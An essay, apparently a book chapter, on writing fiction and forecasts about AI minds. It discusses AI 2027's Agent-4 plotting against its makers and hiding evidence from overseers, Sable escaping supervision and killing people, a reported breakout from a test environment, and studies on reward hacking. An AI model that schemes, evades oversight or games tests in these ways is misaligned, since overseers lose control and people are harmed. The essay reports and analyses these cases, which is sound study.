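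Anthropic both studies and sells Claude, so outside opinion matters. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, questioned the researchers over several rounds while the work was in progress. Their paper, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), records that the Anthropic report changed partly in response. Anthropic also released its code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download. *J-Space* concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has experiences.

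The findings suggest a mind that is human-like in the part it can talk about and largely unknown elsewhere. They also count against one reading of *Blindsight*. If the J-space does the job that conscious access does in people, then hard reasoning seems to need something like it, and a species without it might be fluent but not very clever. Watts could reply that information can be available for reasoning without anyone experiencing it. His scramblers require only that, and the experiments don't rule it out.

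### Taking the person out of the draft

A writer who wants a mind stranger than Claude can start by removing a human limit. Barrett and Keil's list is a good source of these limits. A mind might attend to everything at once, have no particular location or need no senses. The writer should state the change early and plainly, as a specific fact about what the mind can do, because readers who know only that it is "incomprehensible" will still imagine a person.

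Ordinary words then bring the limit back. Barrett and Keil note that beginning a sentence with "Then God" places a timeless being in time. "Finished", "noticed" and "turned to" similarly misdescribe a mind that attends to everything at once, since each implies that it had been attending to something else. An author can search the draft for such words, and can also borrow the psychologists' test by having a friend read a chapter, do something else for ten minutes, and then answer questions about it. If the friend remembers the mind finishing one conversation before it began another, and the chapter never said so, the chapter hasn't conveyed how strange the mind is.

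Language models offer some odd material that fiction has hardly used. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked to name the language, Claude said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, it changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in perfect Spanish. A character like this could hold a conversation with anyone, and the people talking to it would slowly realise that the part of it that answers questions doesn't know what the rest is doing.

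## Writing a scenario that is offered as a forecast

Forecasters who write stories about future machines have to choose the motives, dates and consequences they think most likely and defend those choices, whereas a novelist can give a machine any motive that readers will believe.

Forecasters write stories partly because a bare probability is hard to argue with. Someone can put the chance of disaster by 2035 at 10 per cent without deciding how it would happen, but to tell the story they have to decide what a company does when its machine misbehaves, who finds out and how a rival government reacts. Writing this down exposes steps that don't fit together, and dates let other people check the story as the years pass.

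A forecast scenario becomes harder to write when the story reaches minds smarter than the forecaster's. Nobody can predict exactly what such minds will do, but the scenario has to say something about it. A novelist can keep them out of view, but a forecaster who does that leaves out what readers most want to know.

### How AI 2027 was made

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a short scenario in August 2021 called "What 2026 Looks Like". He got many things wrong, but he foresaw the rise of chatbots, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing 100 million dollars, all more than a year before ChatGPT. In April 2025 he published a much longer scenario, "AI 2027", with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander.

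Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues began AI 2027 from the present, wrote the story up to mid-2025, and kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis as in a war game, and took comments from more than 100 readers. Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier. The team later added a second ending in which people stay in control. According to notes by Kokotajlo and Lifland, this ending was harder to write because they had to get from a bad situation to a good outcome.

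The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose models do more and more of its research. The table shows how much faster OpenBrain improves its training methods than it would without AI.

| Date in the story | Newest model | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 times |
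| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times |

In the autumn, the safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. In one ending, a committee votes to keep using it. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The American and Chinese AIs then agree on a joint successor, which kills nearly everyone in 2030.

*AI 2027* covers 2025 and 2026 in five instalments, 2027 month by month, and 2028 to 2030 in one chapter a year. For the period before superintelligence, it gives the power use of data centres, the cost of training and a plan for stealing a model in 25 pieces. After that it gives some numbers, such as a million new robots a month by the end of 2028, but doesn't explain the science behind advances such as the new medicines that "arrive weekly". It warns that the story gets much less reliable after 2026,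 when it can no longer be based on extending straight-line trends, and that the developments of 2027 could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower.

### Agent-5 the lobbyist

Agent-4 reasons in "neuralese", passing long lists of numbers back to itself instead of writing in words. A word fragment chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits of information, and one of these lists might carry over a thousand times more. Neither people nor Agent-3 can read the lists, so *AI 2027* can only summarise Agent-4's thinking. It describes Agent-4's wants as a jumble of drives left by training, such as doing research, gaining knowledge and influence, and not being shut down. It compares Agent-4 with a chief executive who treats regulations as a nuisance, and admits that this risks making it seem too human.

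The drives have stranger results at the end of AI 2027. After the people are dead, bioengineered creatures, related to humans as corgis are to wolves, sit in something like offices and excitedly approve of everything the AIs do. Training had rewarded Agent-4 for impressing its judges, so it keeps these creatures as judges. The scenario follows one specific motive to an outcome that few readers would have guessed.

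Agent-5 is harder to write, because it is supposed to be far better at politics than any human. AI 2027 gives it an ordinary plan, in which it offers good advice, trades favours between senators and keeps worrying evidence from the committee. The scenario points out that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at this as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is probably its best answer to Vinge's Law. A real Agent-5 would no doubt find a better plan, but the scenario doesn't need to include it if a plan that people can think of would be enough.

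Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors say their goal in *AI 2027* is accuracy, and that the story recommends nothing. Kokotajlo told Jasmine Sun in an interview that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would happen. Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, describes two ways to read the scenario, as a forecast or as speculative fiction that grew out of the beliefs of the AI laboratories, and recommends both.

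The title misled many readers because 2027 was the year in which the authors thought human-level AI was most likely to arrive (the mode), not the year by which they gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving (the median). Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, 2028 15 per cent, 2029 12 per cent and 2030 10 per cent, and spreads the rest over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the combined chance first passes 50 per cent. Lifland's actual median for an AI that could do all of a top company's coding was also 2030.

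### Sable

The second part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a three-chapter story about an AI called Sable. The rest of the book argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and that governments should stop companies from building it.

Sable belongs to a company called Galvanic. It has a lasting memory and thinks mostly in numbers instead of words. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it also performs better the more machines it runs on at once. Galvanic uses 200,000 chips to run Sable on famous unsolved mathematical problems. While working on them, Sable concludes that it could get more of what it wants without supervision. It escapes, makes money, recruits people and releases a virus that gives its victims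 cancer, so people come to depend on AI for treatment and for the work of those who have died. Sable becomes superintelligent only after this, and it uses up the Earth.

Yudkowsky and Soares give no year for these events, and on the book's website they explain their choices as a novelist might. They chose the setting because it was plausible and easy to write. They made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge, much as Yudkowsky advises authors to strengthen the opposition to a brilliant character. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say they picked an unusually slow and comprehensible path. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have gone from the opening of its first chapter straight to its last. They give up some realism to stay longer in the period that people can follow.

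The narrator translates Sable's thoughts into English while warning that Sable doesn't think in English. Stanisław Lem did much the same with Golem XIV, which announces that it is simplifying. A clever criminal could understand Sable's early plans, but the story gets much vaguer once Sable is superintelligent.

Unlike Kokotajlo and his co-authors, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their scenario "isn't a prediction". In the book's online *Resources for Part II*, they explain that stories can be compelling in ways that dry reasoning can't, but warn against becoming fixated on one.

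### Checking AI 2027 against events

Because AI 2027 dates its predictions, two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, could grade them. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
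|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly rate of revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on how they combined the results. They averaged within categories such as revenue and compute (the computing power used to train and run models), then across categories, because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. Counting each prediction equally would have given a median of 84 per cent. They also found that AI had sped up research less than they had assumed even for early 2025. The length of coding task that AI could handle was on schedule according to their original model, but well behind the schedule in a graph they had published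 with an error in it.

Authors who grade their own predictions can be generous, and some of these predictions were easy. One reader asked how the two authors could score the size of the leader's advantage without naming the leader. But they published a spreadsheet of their measurements, which few people who write about the future do.

In July 2026 they raised their estimate of the pace of progress to about 75 per cent of the scenario's. Simply stretching the timeline to match would put the scenario's 2027 events between about August 2027 and the end of 2028, rather than between late 2027 and mid-2029, as at the earlier 65 per cent. They expect somewhat later dates, because spending on compute can't keep growing so fast.

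Evidence from the rest of 2026 is mixed but mostly suggests faster progress. The scenario had the leading company earning at a rate of 55 billion dollars a year by 2026, and Reuters reported in August, citing a source, that Anthropic had already passed 65 billion. The scenario also had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. METR found in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That looks close to the forecast, though METR's range was wide and it used a different baseline.

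AI 2027 seems to have been less successful at imagining how machines would misbehave. Its Agent-4 stays in its data centre and plots quietly, because escaping would bring little benefit and might get it caught. The real OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did leave their test environment. Nobody has shown that they had a long-term plan, so the incident doesn't refute the scenario's picture of a plotting machine, but it suggests that clumsy, visible misbehaviour may come first.

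### Ten steps at 80 per cent

Adding detail to a scenario usually makes it more persuasive, but always makes it less probable. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. With 20 steps it is about 1 per cent. Yet readers who find each step reasonable tend to finish the story believing it.

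Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this effect in professional forecasters in a 1983 paper, "Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning". At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second event includes the first, so it can't be more likely, but the typical estimate was 0.14 per cent for the break alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion followed by the break. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

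In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are worth working through even if each is unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that a specific scenario is unlikely, but they reply that Sable's story follows one of many routes to the same end. That can be a good answer, just as people can foresee that a beginner will lose to Deep Blue without foreseeing the moves.

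The reply works only if there is separate reason to think that other routes lead to the same outcome. Superintelligence has no record of past games, so the reply depends entirely on the general argument, as Yudkowsky and Soares say themselves. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that this argument is also too vague and that their book relies on parables to support it. Yudkowsky and Soares invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. Such a story wouldn't settle the matter, because it would be just as improbable as a detailed story of disaster.

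An author can make the objection much weaker by separating the steps that the ending needs from those that only fill in the picture. If only four of the ten steps matter, and each has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of the ending is 0.8⁴, about 41 per cent. AI 2027 does some of this. It says its story doesn't need superhuman persuasion, but would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the machines still reasoned in readable English. It also says that Agent-4 might quite plausibly care about people to some extent, which would change the ending more than anything else. In a small test of the same kind, a video about Sable left out the AI's lasting memory and its improvement with more machines, and the story was still about a dangerous AI.

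### Whether stories make one future look inevitable

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, makes a different criticism in "The Politics of Superintelligence" (*Noema* magazine, December 2025). He argues that stories about superintelligence make one imagined future look inevitable. People then discuss how to prepare for superintelligence instead of whether to build it, and pay less attention to the harm that AI already does. He also argues that the companies building it gain authority because they seem to be the only ones able to manage what is coming.

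At least one powerful reader, the American vice-president JD Vance, seems to fit his charge. In May 2025 Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read AI 2027. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China wouldn't pause too. In the story, OpenBrain's leaders make the same argument for keeping Agent-4, with fatal results. Fisher and Severini describe how the race can feed on itself, since believing that transformative AI is coming gives everyone a reason to try to build it first. They suspect that writers who think the change is only probable often slip into the habits of those who treat it as certain, such as Vinge and Kurzweil.

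*AI 2027* says its authors are not trying to bring their story about and hope it doesn't come true. The plot supports this, because it splits at a six-to-four committee vote that two members could have reversed by changing their minds. Jedlička's complaint that nobody in such scenarios resists fits *AI 2027* poorly, since a whistleblower goes to the press, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. Larsen has since argued for spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan he was discussing calls for a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the work altogether.

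These are good answers to the claim that the authors think the future is fixed, but they don't address O'Sullivan's point about what readers take from a story. In the ending where the vote is to continue, public resistance changes nothing, so a reader may conclude that ten people in a room decide the future. Both endings also include superintelligence. The authors offered prizes for alternative scenarios, and in January 2026 the AI Futures Project published one in which several superhuman AIs compete for control. A writer who takes O'Sullivan seriously could add a scenario in which voters, courts or unions make the decisive choice, or in which the machines stop improving.

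### Whether stories teach machines how to behave

Scenarios and novels may also affect AI directly, because developers train language models on text that includes stories about AI. If most of those stories show machines turning on people, a model might learn that this is what machines do. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in a March 2025 essay. AI 2027 also says that ideas from science fiction seem to turn up in how real AIs behave.

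Models can learn how to act from a description alone. In "Taken Out of Context" (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. When the researchers told a model that it was Pangolin and asked it a question in English, it could answer in German without having seen an example. This worked only if the training text repeated the description in many wordings.

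In January 2025 Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to bad behaviour in "Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking". Reward hacking means getting high marks without doing the task properly, for example by altering the tests that check a model's code. They wrote two sets of artificial documents, one claiming that Claude often does this and one claiming that it never does. Neither set contained examples of cheating. Models trained on the first set flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively and occasionally overwrote the tests. The kind of further training that companies give their products removed the worst of this, though some subtler effects remained.

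The best controlled study so far is "Alignment Pretraining" (January 2026), by Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, so they could control how much of the training text was about AI. Some models were trained on extra artificial documents in which AIs behave badly, and others on documents in which AIs behave well. The researchers then described situations to the models and asked what they would do. The documents about badly behaved AIs made models choose harmful actions more often, but those about well-behaved AIs had a larger effect, cutting harmful choices from 45 per cent to 9. Further training as an assistant weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

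These were small models by today's standards, and the researchers asked them what they would do instead of watching them act. The documents were also written for the purpose and added in bulk, and many described situations like the ones in the questions. A single novel has much less influence. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion fragments of text, and a novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 of these, or one part in 115 million. A famous story has more effect than that because people write so much about it, but developers can easily outweigh it by adding other text.

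The evidence gives authors a modest reason to write some machines that behave well under pressure and to show in detail why they do. Such machines are also harder to write than another HAL. People may still need to read warnings, and the evidence isn't a good reason to stop writing them.
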